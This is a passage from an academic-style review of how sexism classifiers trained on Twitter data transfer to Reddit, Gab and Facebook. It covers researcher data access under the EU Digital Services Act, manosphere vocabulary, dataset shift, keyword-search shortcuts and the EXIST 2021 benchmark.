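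On Facebook, researchers' main tool was CrowdTangle, a Meta service that tracked posts on public pages and groups. It was always of limited use for studying sexism because it did not supply the text of comments, where much of the abuse appears. Meta closed it in August 2024 and directed researchers to the Meta Content Library. Researchers must apply for access to the library, and they mostly analyse posts inside a controlled online environment, with tight limits on what they can export. The library may be enough for counting sexist posts, but it does not suit teams that want to publish a labelled dataset for others to train on, so it is unlikely to produce a Facebook benchmark that could compete with the Twitter ones.

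Gab research has depended heavily on a single collection of public posts, distributed by Pushshift, that runs from the site's opening in August 2016 to October 2018. Anyone with a copy can use it without an API, and posts do not vanish from it. But it contains nothing more recent, so a classifier that does well on it may still miss newer slang. If a researcher compares it with recent tweets, any differences may be due to the time period as well as the site.

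### Researcher access under European law

The European Union has tried to reopen some of this data by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires "very large online platforms" to give researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU. These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The risks named in the law include negative effects in relation to gender-based violence (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so research on online misogyny has a good claim to qualify.

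The rules differ for public and internal data. For public posts, which matter most for training a text classifier, researchers apply to the platform itself and must meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator. The European Commission set out that procedure on 2 July 2025, as described in Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*.

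X is the main test of whether the Commission can enforce these rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) lists three grounds: lack of transparency, the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks for "verified" accounts, and failure to give researchers access to public data.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X is to screen applications for data access faster, give eligible researchers public data free of charge, and drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape public posts (copy them from the site with a program). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses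 in how X would audit the changes, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

X's six months to carry out the plan end around mid-January 2027, and it must then submit an independent audit. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know whether researchers will get what X has promised. X is also challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government, and the EU has said it will defend its decision, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

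Facebook already has the same duties, and Reddit will soon. The European Commission designated Reddit a very large platform on 31 August 2026, and it must comply by January 2027 (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). If all three companies comply, a European team could for the first time demand public posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook under one law, making it easier to collect data from all three in the same way and over the same months.

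*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which the social scientist Katrin Weller called Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution. The article gives researchers access to posts for a particular purpose but no right to publish them, so new datasets may still consist of post IDs, which stop working when the posts are deleted. The research must also concern risks in the EU, so the Brazilian team that scraped X because it could not afford the API would probably have struggled to qualify with a study of Brazilian Portuguese. Gab is far below the size threshold, so Article 40 does not require it to give researchers access.

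## How sexist language and community norms differ between the sites

Sexist posts on the four sites differ in their vocabulary, their targets and how openly hostile they are. Much of the Twitter abuse that researchers have studied targets individual women, while members of Reddit's anti-feminist forums mostly write about women in general, in their own slang. Gab users post hateful words more often than Twitter users do, but a smaller share of Gab's hate concerns gender. Researchers know least about Facebook. Most of the measurements date from before 2020, and several rely on counting words from a list, a method that often fails to distinguish sexist posts from posts about sexism.

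The sites also give people different amounts of space and different surroundings:

| Site | Maximum length | What a reader sees around a post |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 140 characters until November 2017, then 280; up to 25,000 for paying users since 2023 | The tweet it answers, if any, and the accounts it names |
| Reddit | 10,000 characters for a comment | The subreddit's name and rules, the opening post and the chain of replies |
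| Facebook | 8,000 characters for a comment | The page, the post or news story under discussion, and other comments |
| Gab | 300 characters in early 2018; 3,000 for paying users | The post it answers and sometimes a topic or category |

Most posts are far shorter than the sites' length limits. Many labelled datasets contain only the text of each post, so a classifier cannot use the surrounding context.

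### Twitter

Strangers can address any public account on Twitter, so people who don't know each other can abuse the same woman at the same time. *Exploring Misogyny across the Manosphere in Reddit* (Farrell, Fernandez and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study of 76,275 tweets from the summer of 2013 about Caroline Criado-Perez, a British feminist campaigner. The study grouped users into communities whose members were connected only by supporting or abusing her.

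*Shooting the Messenger?* examined hostile messages to journalists and media outlets on social media. Women received far more sexist messages than men did, but insults and political hate varied little by sex. An insult to a woman is therefore weak evidence of sexism.

Tweets about a public figure often make sense only to readers who know the story. In their study of tweets about Amber Heard, Strathern and Pfeffer counted several kinds of remark as implicit misogyny, including doubts about her version of events, claims that she wanted money or attention, and declarations of support for Johnny Depp. Including support for Depp is debatable, since someone might side with him because of the evidence. A tweet that says only "she's doing it for the money" is hard to label without knowing who "she" is and what she has done.

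Researchers disagree about how explicit abuse on Twitter is. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe Twitter abuse of all kinds as full of strong words and personal bullying, but they support this with examples rather than counts. By contrast, many of the tweets about Heard are misogynistic without swear words, perhaps because they were collected by searching for her account name rather than for insults. Tweets to well-known women probably contain plenty of both explicit and implicit abuse, and the standard datasets probably exaggerate the explicit share because most were built by keyword search.

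Those datasets can also be narrow in subject. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) reports that more than a tenth of the sexism data in a Twitter collection came from one very specific topic.

### Reddit and the manosphere

Most research on sexism on Reddit concerns the manosphere, a loose network of forums, blogs and video channels about men's issues, many of them hostile to women. Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*, describe four main groups:

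- **Men's rights activists** argue that laws and institutions discriminate against men, for instance over child custody.
- **MGTOW**, short for "men going their own way", believe that society is rigged against men and that men should give up on women altogether.
- **Pick-up artists** trade techniques for seducing women, some of which amount to harassment.
- **Incels**, or involuntary celibates, are mostly young men who feel rejected by women and are often enraged about it.

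The groups share a vocabulary that outsiders may not recognise. A glossary in MEL Magazine defines a "Chad" as a man whom all women supposedly want, a "Stacy" as a woman who wants only Chads, and a "beta" as a man inferior to a Chad. The "red pill" is the belief that society has turned against men. The "black pill" is a version popular with incels, who think that looks decide everything and nothing can be done about it. "Femoid" is a dehumanising word for a woman.

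Much of this language attacks other men. "Beta" and "cuck" are insults for men, and *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) describes incels' contempt for pick-up artists and MGTOW members' criticism of men's rights activists. A hostile post from the manosphere may therefore not be sexist towards women.

A post can also be sexist without containing any unusual words. Veronika Koller, a linguist at Lancaster University whose team studied 11 million words from five manosphere subreddits, told MEL Magazine that members usually state their beliefs about women as absolute rules. She thinks this rigidity matters as much as the vocabulary.

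Farrell and colleagues measured the vocabulary in about 6 million posts and comments from seven subreddits, written between 2011 and January 2019. They started from existing lists of slurs, violent verbs and incel slang, and one researcher sorted 1,300 terms into nine categories based on feminist theory. A program then looked for those terms in every post. Four of the subreddits show how hard the results are to interpret:

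| Subreddit | Members | Posts with "hostility" words | Posts with "stoicism" words | Matches in all nine categories, per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/MGTOW | Men going their own way | 10.3% | 1.4% | 23.2 |
| r/Braincels | Incels | 9.2% | 8.8% | 27.7 |
| r/IncelTears | Critics who repost what incels write | 9.4% | 7.2% | 27.9 |
| r/IncelsWithoutHate | Incels who say they reject hatred | 8.6% | 9.7% | 29.8 |

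Farrell and colleagues present the last column as the percentage of posts that are misogynistic, but it is the sum of the nine categories. Their method counts a post with words from two categories twice, so the true percentage of posts with a listed word is probably lower.

The bigger problem is that the incels and their critics get almost the same scores. The "stoicism" list includes "incel" and "Chad", which are hard to avoid when discussing incels. Other lists include "female", "hate", "hit" and "black". Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that word lists miss context, and they say r/IncelTears scores high because its users often quote other forums. Their figures are useful for comparing vocabularies, but not for estimating how many posts are sexist.

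Farrell and colleagues also concluded that misogyny in these communities was rising. They graphed the number of matching posts per week, which would rise anyway as more people joined. Ribeiro and colleagues have better evidence because they divided matches by the total number of words. They studied 28.8 million posts, 22.1 million from 51 subreddits and the rest from six independent forums. They also removed the communities' own names from Farrell and colleagues' lists, along with the categories for racism, homophobia and physical violence. Misogynistic terms still became more frequent among MGTOW from 2015 to 2019 and among incels from 2016.

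Ribeiro and colleagues then compared the communities with Gab and with 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for hate. Between 2.4 and 3.7 of every 1,000 words on Gab matched the misogyny list, compared with between 6.6 and 8.1 on the 4chan board. By 2019, the rate among incels had reached roughly Gab's level, and the rate among MGTOW roughly the 4chan board's. The researchers also scored posts for toxicity with Perspective. Incel and MGTOW posts were about as toxic as Gab's, while those from pick-up artists' subreddits scored lower.

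A dataset of Reddit posts could be nearly as hostile as Gab or much milder, depending on the subreddits. Ribeiro and colleagues' 51 manosphere subreddits account for only about 0.4% of Reddit's posts. This estimate uses their random sample of 0.5% of Reddit, which has 28 million posts and so implies a total of about 5.6 billion. Sexism elsewhere on Reddit may use little manosphere slang.

A subreddit's name can help a reader, since it often indicates what its members believe. For example, r/MensRights and r/MensLib are both about problems men face, but the first is anti-feminist and the second is pro-feminist.

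### Gab

Gab is the easiest of the three alternatives to compare with Twitter, because its posts were similar in form. For *What is Gab?*, Zannettou, Bradlyn and colleagues (2018) collected 22 million posts by 336,752 users from August 2016 to January 2018. They found a word from a hate speech dictionary in 5.4% of the posts, which was 2.4 times the rate on Twitter (implying about 2.3% of tweets) and less than half the rate on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board.

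Post length may explain part of the gap, because a longer post has more chances to contain a listed word. Gab allowed 300 characters, while Twitter allowed only 140 for most of the period. The dictionary covers all kinds of hate, so the ratio may not apply to sexism.

Hate on Gab seems to be less focused on women than hate on Twitter. *Characterizing (Un)moderated Textual Data in Social Systems* (2021) sorted hateful posts from both sites by type. Gender accounted for 27% of Gab's hateful posts, slightly less than disability, while sexual orientation and ethnicity each accounted for more than 20%. Gender had a larger share on Twitter, where the slur "c*nt" alone appeared in 45% of hateful posts, compared with about 22% on Gab.

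The two studies can be combined to estimate gendered hate roughly. If 27% of the hateful posts on Gab and at least 45% of those on Twitter concern gender, about 1.5% of Gab posts and at least 1.0% of tweets contain gendered hate. Gab's rate would be at most about 1.4 times Twitter's. This assumes that the two studies' hateful posts are comparable, which is uncertain, and some of the slurs were surely aimed at men. Still, Gab probably did not have 2.4 times as much sexism as Twitter.

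Word counts can't identify hate expressed without slurs, which is one reason to use human labels. In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022) had at least three people label each of 27,665 Gab posts for hateful rhetoric and the groups it targeted. One target category is gender, which covers more than women, so a post labelled as gender-based hate isn't always sexist in the sense EDOS uses.

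Most Gab users were conservative, male and white, according to *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018). News and politics were the most popular categories for posts, so sexist remarks on Gab often come up in arguments about politicians, immigration or religion. *Welcome to Gab Alt Right Discourses* (2020) found that the main discussions on Gab resembled those on forums such as Reddit's r/TheRedPill, so Gab's language may be closer to the manosphere's than to Twitter's.

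The EDOS labels give the best available estimate of how explicit the sexism on Gab and Reddit is, although Kirk and colleagues report the two sites together. Of the sexist posts, 47% openly insult or demean women, 9% threaten or encourage harm, and 10% defend discrimination or mistreatment. The remaining 34% fall under "animosity", the category for subtle sexism, but more than half of those use a gendered slur casually, as in telling a man to stop being "a little bitch". Only about 16% of the sexist posts consist of stereotypes, backhanded compliments or condescending advice. Most of the sexist posts in this dataset therefore use explicit language, partly because Kirk and colleagues looked for such language.

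### Facebook

Researchers see only public Facebook content, such as comments on the pages of newspapers, politicians and celebrities, so the women attacked in their data are often people in the news. If sexism is different in private groups, for example because members know each other or expect agreement, researchers can't learn that from public comments.

*Hate of the Nation*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, is one of the few studies to cover Facebook together with Twitter and Reddit. It examined public messages from August 2022 for hate of all kinds. Coders called a message "plausibly hateful" if it had several possible readings and a reasonable one was hateful. Ofcom warns that the messages are not a representative sample, so the results can't show how common sexism is on each site.

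Whiting and colleagues, whom Strathern and Pfeffer cite, analysed Facebook comments on Heard's accusations against Depp. Some commenters blamed the victim, some the alleged perpetrator and some the couple, while others withheld judgement or had mixed reactions. People can blame a victim in polite language, so a classifier that looks for insults would miss many such comments.

The visible comments on Facebook are probably subtler than posts on Gab. Before 2025, Facebook's software removed many openly abusive comments, so those that remained would tend to be milder. Khondaker and colleagues describe readers' comments on Fox News as abusive by implication, without strong words. But those comments are not from Facebook, and no study here directly measures how much of the abuse on Facebook is subtle.

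### One sentence with two meanings

Under a local newspaper's Facebook post about a marathon, the comment "She hit the wall at 30" means that a runner ran out of energy 30 kilometres into the race. On r/MGTOW, it would mean that a woman lost her looks at age 30, because "the wall" is manosphere slang for the age at which women supposedly stop being attractive.

Annotators who saw only the text would have to guess, and those who didn't know the slang would probably label both posts "not sexist". A word list would do no better. Farrell and colleagues list "hit" under physical violence, so their program would count both posts as violent.

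### What has changed since

Reddit has closed many of the communities in these studies. It banned r/Incels in November 2017 and r/Braincels in September 2019. In January 2020 it quarantined r/MGTOW, so visitors saw a warning before entering and the forum no longer appeared in searches. That June, Reddit introduced a rule against communities that promote hatred based on identity, and it banned r/MGTOW in August 2021. The two largest subreddits in Farrell and colleagues' study are therefore gone. The Reddit comments in EDOS date from 2016 to 2018, when both groups were thriving.

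After Reddit banned r/Incels, some users moved elsewhere, and an independent forum opened within hours. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the forum's average toxicity score was about 0.3, compared with 0.2 on the incel subreddits at the time of the ban. They caution that differences in post length could explain part of the increase.

After Musk's takeover in October 2022, Twitter cut many of its moderators and let many suspended users return. In April 2023 it began labelling some hateful posts and showing them to fewer people, where it might previously have made their authors delete them. X's rules still forbid attacks on people because of their gender, but openly hostile posts probably stay up more often. All the Twitter measurements in this section are older than these changes, so they may not describe X.

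Meta relaxed Facebook's rules in January 2025. It dropped a ban on calling women household objects and explicitly allowed users to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs. It also stopped using software to search for less serious violations and began waiting for users to report them. Some sexist comments that Facebook would once have removed are therefore more likely to remain for researchers to collect.

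Gab's approach has changed least. In 2018 it prohibited illegal pornography, the promotion of terrorism, threats and the publication of private information, but not hate speech. *Antisemitism on Gab*, published in March 2025 by INACH, a network of organisations that oppose online hate, reports that Gab still had no guidelines on hate speech.

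## Why a classifier loses accuracy on another site

A sexism classifier can lose accuracy on a new site because people there word their posts differently, because sexist posts are rarer, or because the annotators count different things as sexist. Training data collected by keyword search make the loss worse, since a model can score well on such data by recognising a few words. Experiments have measured each of these effects. But datasets from different sites usually differ in all these ways, so a lower score on the new site's data doesn't show that the site itself is the cause.

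### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the text of a post and y for its label, sexist or not sexist. A collection of labelled posts has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of text and label. Most machine learning methods assume that the posts a model meets later come from the same distribution as its training posts. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, discuss three main ways in which this assumption fails:

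| Name | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the wording of posts | A forum's slang never occurs in the training tweets |
| Prior probability shift, also called label shift | P(y), the base rate | 24% of the training posts are sexist, but only 1% of posts on the new site |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the label that a particular text receives | One team labels posts that criticise sexism as sexist, and another doesn't |

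Covariate shift can lower accuracy because models make good estimates only for texts that resemble their training data. A model that has never seen the incel word "femoid", for example, has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

Under prior probability shift, the proportion of sexist posts changes, but sexist posts and other posts each look the same as before. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of sexist posts and 2% of other posts. By Bayes' theorem, a post with that word has a 76% chance of being sexist if 24% of all posts are sexist, but only a 9% chance if 1% are. P(y given x) can therefore change even when people's views of what counts as sexism stay the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes this point in general terms. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct a model's probabilities for a known new base rate. Concept shift has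 no such formula, because the relationship between text and label has changed in an unknown way.

Sentences of the form "women should be protected" can illustrate concept shift. *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini, 2019) treats them as not misogynous, but they could well be sexist under a definition that includes benevolent sexism.

Samory and colleagues measured how much labels can differ on the same texts. They took 678 of the tweets that Talat and Hovy had labelled sexist and had five crowdworkers judge each one under a new definition of sexism. A majority judged 278 of them (41%) sexist. In a sample of 678 tweets that other researchers had collected as examples of benevolent sexism, the figure was 183 (27%). A classifier that reproduced Talat and Hovy's labels perfectly would flag all of the first 678 tweets, and its precision on them would be 0.41 under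 the new definition.

### What a lower base rate does to precision

The effect of the base rate is simple to calculate. Let b be the share of posts that are sexist, r the classifier's recall, and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-sexist posts that it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this to 10,000 posts and a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10.

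| Sexist posts in the collection | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Macro F1 | Share of all posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 45% |
| 24% | 1,920 | 760 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 27% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 11% |

The classifier distinguishes sexist from non-sexist posts equally well in every row. When only 1% of posts are sexist, though, it wrongly flags far more non-sexist posts than it finds sexist ones, and a moderator would have to read about 13 flagged posts to find one sexist post. To get back to a precision of 0.72, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.3%.

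The simplest way to estimate how common sexist posts are is to run a classifier and report the share of posts it flags, which González and colleagues call "classify and count". If 1% of posts were sexist, this classifier would give an estimate of 10.7%. It would also understate differences between sites. If 2% of posts on another site were sexist, the estimate there would be 11.4%, so a site with twice as much sexism would appear to have only about 7% more.

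*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of general hate speech, tested classifiers at realistic base rates. The researchers took random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, and no sample reached 2%. The researchers then measured the average precision of publicly available models, including Google's Perspective. This metric, which summarises precision over every possible threshold for flagging a post, was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

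Part of that fall occurs because average precision depends on the base rate. A model that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so the measure drops when hate becomes rarer, even if the model separates the two classes just as well. But Tonneau and colleagues also found real weaknesses. Among the 50 tweets that the best model scored as most hateful in each sample, about a third were offensive without being hateful, and some of the neutral ones quoted someone else's hate speech. The academic datasets also emphasised different target groups from the ones people attacked that day. A change of site probably explains little of the fall, since Twitter is also the main source of academic hate speech data.

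### Shortcuts learned from keyword searches

Machine learning researchers say a model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a word that merely happens to go with the label in its training posts. Collecting those posts by keyword search easily creates shortcuts. On another site, the model will flag harmless posts that contain the search terms and miss sexist posts that don't.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found words in Talat and Hovy's tweets that a classifier could use as shortcuts. They merged the sexist and racist tweets into one abusive class and calculated which words were most strongly associated with it. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because the search had returned many tweets about whether women should commentate on football. In a Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues, which was sampled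 almost at random, the top words were nearly all swear words and slurs.

To test how this affected a classifier, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on Talat and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive. The classifier's precision was therefore no higher than about 7%, even though the training data and the test tweets both came from Twitter.

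Wiegand and colleagues also removed suspicious words from the dataset, then retrained and retested the classifier. Without 25 topic words such as "football", its F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Without the 17 search terms that Talat and Hovy had used, it fell to 0.76. These are notable drops because each list covers only a tiny part of the vocabulary, and Wiegand and colleagues believe that many other biased words remained. The problem also occurs on Facebook. In a dataset collected from selected pages on topics that attract abuse, common Arabic names were strongly associated with the abusive label.

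Words for women can also become shortcuts, which matters more for sexism because they are common on every site. Nozza and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 tweets from a 2018 misogyny competition. They then built 1,464 artificial sentences by putting different words for women into the same templates, half of them hostile ("hit women") and half not ("appreciate women"). Each word appeared equally often in both halves, so it did not predict the label. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random misogynous text above a random harmless one, was 0.72 on real test tweets and 0.63 on the templates. Random guessing would give 0.50. The false-positive rate also varied by word, although the sentences were otherwise identical.

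The templates are short and artificial, so some of the difference may come from their style. Samory and colleagues found similar evidence in real tweets. They wrote a rule that labels a post sexist if it contains a word that refers to gender by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". This rule had a macro F1 of 0.73 on Twitter data with the original researchers' labels. A classifier could score at least that well on those data without distinguishing a sexist remark about women from any other remark about them.

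Abusive posts found by keyword search are sometimes less explicit than those in a random sample. Wiegand and colleagues checked the abusive posts in each dataset against a list of abusive words. In Talat and Hovy's data, 44% of them contained one, compared with 76% in Founta and colleagues' nearly random sample. A search for a subject such as women in sport, unlike a search for insults, returns stereotypes and jokes as well as insults. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) attributes part of the difficulty to abusive language itself, because offensive posts tend to contain certain words however researchers collect them. It concludes that searching for slurs can be useful if the dataset also has enough abuse without slurs and enough harmless uses of the same words.

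### Removing the sexism and keeping the words

Samory and colleagues also tested whether classifiers respond to sexism or to the words around it. They asked crowdworkers to remove the sexism from sexist messages with as few changes as possible. For example, a worker could turn a claim that women are usually less smart than men into a claim that they are usually less tall. Other crowdworkers checked the results, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist.

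They then made two versions of each test set. Both contained sexist tweets, but the non-sexist half was made up of ordinary tweets in one version and the edited ones in the other. A logistic regression model, which adds up a weight for each word in a post, had a macro F1 of around 0.90 on the ordinary version and below 0.70 on the edited version. The other models they trained, including BERT, also did much worse on edited tweets.

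Unlike most comparisons between datasets, this experiment used the same collections of sexist tweets, the same share of sexist posts (half) and the same definition of sexism in both versions. The lower score must therefore come from the non-sexist posts, which now shared most of their words with sexist ones.

The model's weights help explain the result. One of the words it most strongly associated with non-sexist tweets was "Kat", the name of a woman on television. The collection contained many attacks on her that annotators had judged rude but not sexist. Her name would not help the model recognise non-sexist posts on a site where nobody discussed her. When the researchers added edited tweets to the training data, more general words such as "people" and "person" replaced "Kat".

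The fall of more than 0.20 shows that a score of 0.90 can depend heavily on which non-sexist posts are in the test set. That is a serious weakness on manosphere forums and in news comments, where people talk about women constantly and many posts are not sexist. The fall isn't an estimate of what a model would lose on Reddit or Gab, because no real site is full of posts edited to confuse a classifier.

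### A high overall score that hides missed sexism

A classifier can also seem to transfer well while missing most of the sexism. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators labelled each comment either normal or toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the conversation. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then tested the model on tweets, taking the sexist and racist ones from Talat and Hovy and the rest from Founta and colleagues.

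| Label of the tweets | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% |
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% |

The model transferred from Wikipedia to Twitter with a high macro F1 of 0.90, but it missed about 2,500 of the 3,430 sexist tweets. Sexist tweets made up less than 4% of the test set, so these misses hardly affected the overall score. Recalculated from the table, the macro F1 would have been only about 0.01 lower if the model had missed every sexist tweet. Judging whether an abuse classifier works for sexism therefore requires its recall on sexist posts rather than its score on abuse in general.

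Several shifts probably contributed. The definition changed, since a polite remark that women can't drive is sexist but might not make anyone leave a conversation. Consistent with this, the model caught all the sexist tweets in the most openly obscene topic. The subject matter also changed. More than half of the Wikipedia comments were about matters such as editing articles, citing sources and deleting images, and nearly all of those were normal. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a model on such comments alone, it wrongly flagged many normal tweets, apparently because they didn't resemble discussions about editing.

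Removing the normal comments on these subjects from the full training set slightly improved the results on every class. The model caught 30% of sexist tweets, up from 26%. The subjects peculiar to Wikipedia therefore explain only a small part of the failure, and the difference between toxicity and sexism probably explains more.

Samory and colleagues' relabelling showed that the sexist labels are doubtful, so some of the tweets that the model "missed" may have been neither sexist nor toxic. Its true recall on sexism could be higher than 26%, but measuring it would require relabelling the test tweets.

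### Why a lower score doesn't show that the site is to blame

The Wikipedia experiment changed the site, but it also changed the definition, the sampling method, the annotators and the period. Most published tests between two sites have the same problem. One way to judge how much the site matters is to compare tests that cross to another site with tests that don't. Wiegand and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on several datasets and tested it on the others, after reducing every set of labels to "abusive" or "not abusive". These are four of their results, with macro F1 scores:

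| Trained on | Tested on | Does the site change? | Score | Score when trained on the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Founta and colleagues' tweets | Yes | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Founta and colleagues' tweets | Wikipedia comments | Yes | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Talat and Hovy's tweets | Founta and colleagues' tweets | No | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Founta and colleagues' tweets | Talat and Hovy's tweets | No | 0.65 | 0.81 |

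In tests with Wikipedia comments and two sets of tweets, classifiers' scores depended far more on how researchers had built the dataset than on which site the posts came from. Training on another site's data lowered scores by 0.01 to 0.04, while training on a different dataset from the same site lowered them by 0.16 to 0.26. The Wikipedia comments and Founta and colleagues' tweets were sampled in similar ways, and about three quarters of the abusive posts in each contain an abusive word. Talat and Hovy's tweets differ in both respects.

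The site may still matter. Classifiers may detect open insults easily on a new site because people use the same swear words everywhere, but sexism often depends on local slang and shared assumptions. The tests also measure abuse in general, and results for sexism can be very different, as with the Wikipedia model that missed most of the sexist tweets.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, reached a different conclusion about what matters most. They objected that Wiegand and colleagues had compared sampling methods across datasets from different sources, so either the sampling method or the source could explain the results. They therefore compared two sampling methods within a single source, first Wikipedia comments and then Civil Comments, which contains reader comments from a commenting platform. One method took posts at random, and the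 other selected posts on topics that attract abuse, such as immigration and feminism.

| Source | F1 for abusive posts, random sample | F1 for abusive posts, topic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The sampling method changed the score by 0.14 on one source and 0.05 on the other. In the random samples, the scores for the two sources differed by 0.32. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method.

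Their experiment handles sampling well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the site either. Different people labelled the two collections under different rules, and those differences account for part of the 0.32. The researchers also trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, so their scores measure how hard each collection is to classify, not how much worse a classifier does when it moves from one to the other.

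An experiment by Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, comes closer to changing one thing at a time. They collected 100,000 English tweets from 2020 and 2021, with 20,000 each on religion, gender, race, politics and sport. The same pool of 20 annotators labelled all the tweets for hate and offence under one set of guidelines. They then trained BERT on one topic and tested it on another, so the site, period, guidelines and annotators stayed the same.

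On average, these models reached 96% of the score of a model trained on the target topic. Gender was the hardest topic to transfer to, at 91%, a fall from about 0.80 to 0.73. Changing only the topic therefore seems to lower the score fairly little. The drop for hateful tweets may be larger, because Toraman and colleagues weighted each class by its size, and only about 7% of the gender tweets were hateful. Their gender topic also includes sexual orientation, so it is broader than sexism.

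### A design that would isolate the site

To find out how much accuracy a classifier loses because of the site, researchers could apply the same approach to two sites, here called A and B:

1. Collect posts in the same language and from the same months on both sites, using the same sampling method. Random sampling is safest, because a keyword can bring up quite different kinds of posts on each site.
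2. Mix the posts together and have the same annotators label them under one definition, with the same amount of surrounding conversation.
3. Discard posts at random until both collections have the same size and the same share of sexist posts.
4. Train one model on each site's posts and test both models on held-out posts from both sites.

Training one model on site A and another on site B, then testing both models on each site, gives four scores. The most useful comparison is between the two models' scores on site B. Both are tested on the same posts there, so the difficulty of those posts can't explain the gap between the scores. Many studies instead compare the site A model's score on site B with its score on site A, which mixes the accuracy lost by changing sites with any difference in difficulty between the two sets of posts.

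A classifier's lower score on new data can overstate how much accuracy it loses in transfer, because the new data may be harder to classify. Toraman and colleagues' sport model scored 0.85 on tweets about sport and about 0.80 on tweets about politics. A model trained on politics scored only 0.81 on the same political tweets, so nearly all of the 0.05 drop arose because political tweets were harder to classify.

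Researchers would also need to repeat the sampling to see how much scores vary by chance. When Razo and Kübler drew three random samples of 20,000 posts from the same collection, the F1 for abusive posts varied by 0.02 on Wikipedia and 0.03 on Civil Comments. A difference of that size between two sites could therefore be due to chance.

It's less clear whether the design should also match the topics. If people mostly discuss dating on one site and politics on the other, matching topics would show whether the same kind of remark is harder to recognise on the second site, but it would also remove a real difference that a classifier would face in use. A moderator needs the natural mix of topics and the natural base rate to predict how a classifier will perform, while a researcher studying why it fails also needs the matched version. The researcher could then restore one difference at a time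 to see how much each contributes.

EDOS already meets some of these conditions, since one team of annotators labelled equal numbers of Reddit and Gab posts under one set of guidelines. Training on one site's posts and testing on the other's would measure transfer between the two much more cleanly than most existing comparisons, though it would not show how models trained on Twitter perform elsewhere.

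## From Twitter to Gab: the EXIST test

The first edition of EXIST, in 2021, directly tested whether sexism classifiers trained on tweets also work on Gab. The organisers gave teams only tweets to train on, then tested their systems on a mixture of new tweets and Gab posts. The best system labelled 78% of the mixture correctly. However, the official results combine the two sites, so they don't show how well any system did on Gab alone. In a separate analysis, one English classifier labelled 77% of the tweets and 77% of the Gab posts correctly.

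### How the organisers built the test

The EXIST organisers added Gab to compare social networks with and without "content control", since Gab removes far less content than Twitter did (Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2021, *Overview of EXIST 2021*). They began with 116 Spanish and 109 English search terms, mostly expressions used to belittle women. The terms came from earlier research, the Everyday Sexism Project, and Twitter accounts and hashtags where women repeat remarks they have received. The organisers also included terms that are less common in sexist posts, so that the searches would return plenty of harmless posts.

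From December 2020 to February 2021 they collected about 1.2 million tweets containing these terms. They took the training tweets from December and the test tweets from February, and removed from the test set anyone who had also written a training tweet. For Gab, they searched a version of the Pushshift archive that ran to August 2019. The final dataset had three parts:

- 6,977 tweets for training, 3,436 in English and 3,541 in Spanish
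- 3,386 tweets for testing
- 982 Gab posts for testing

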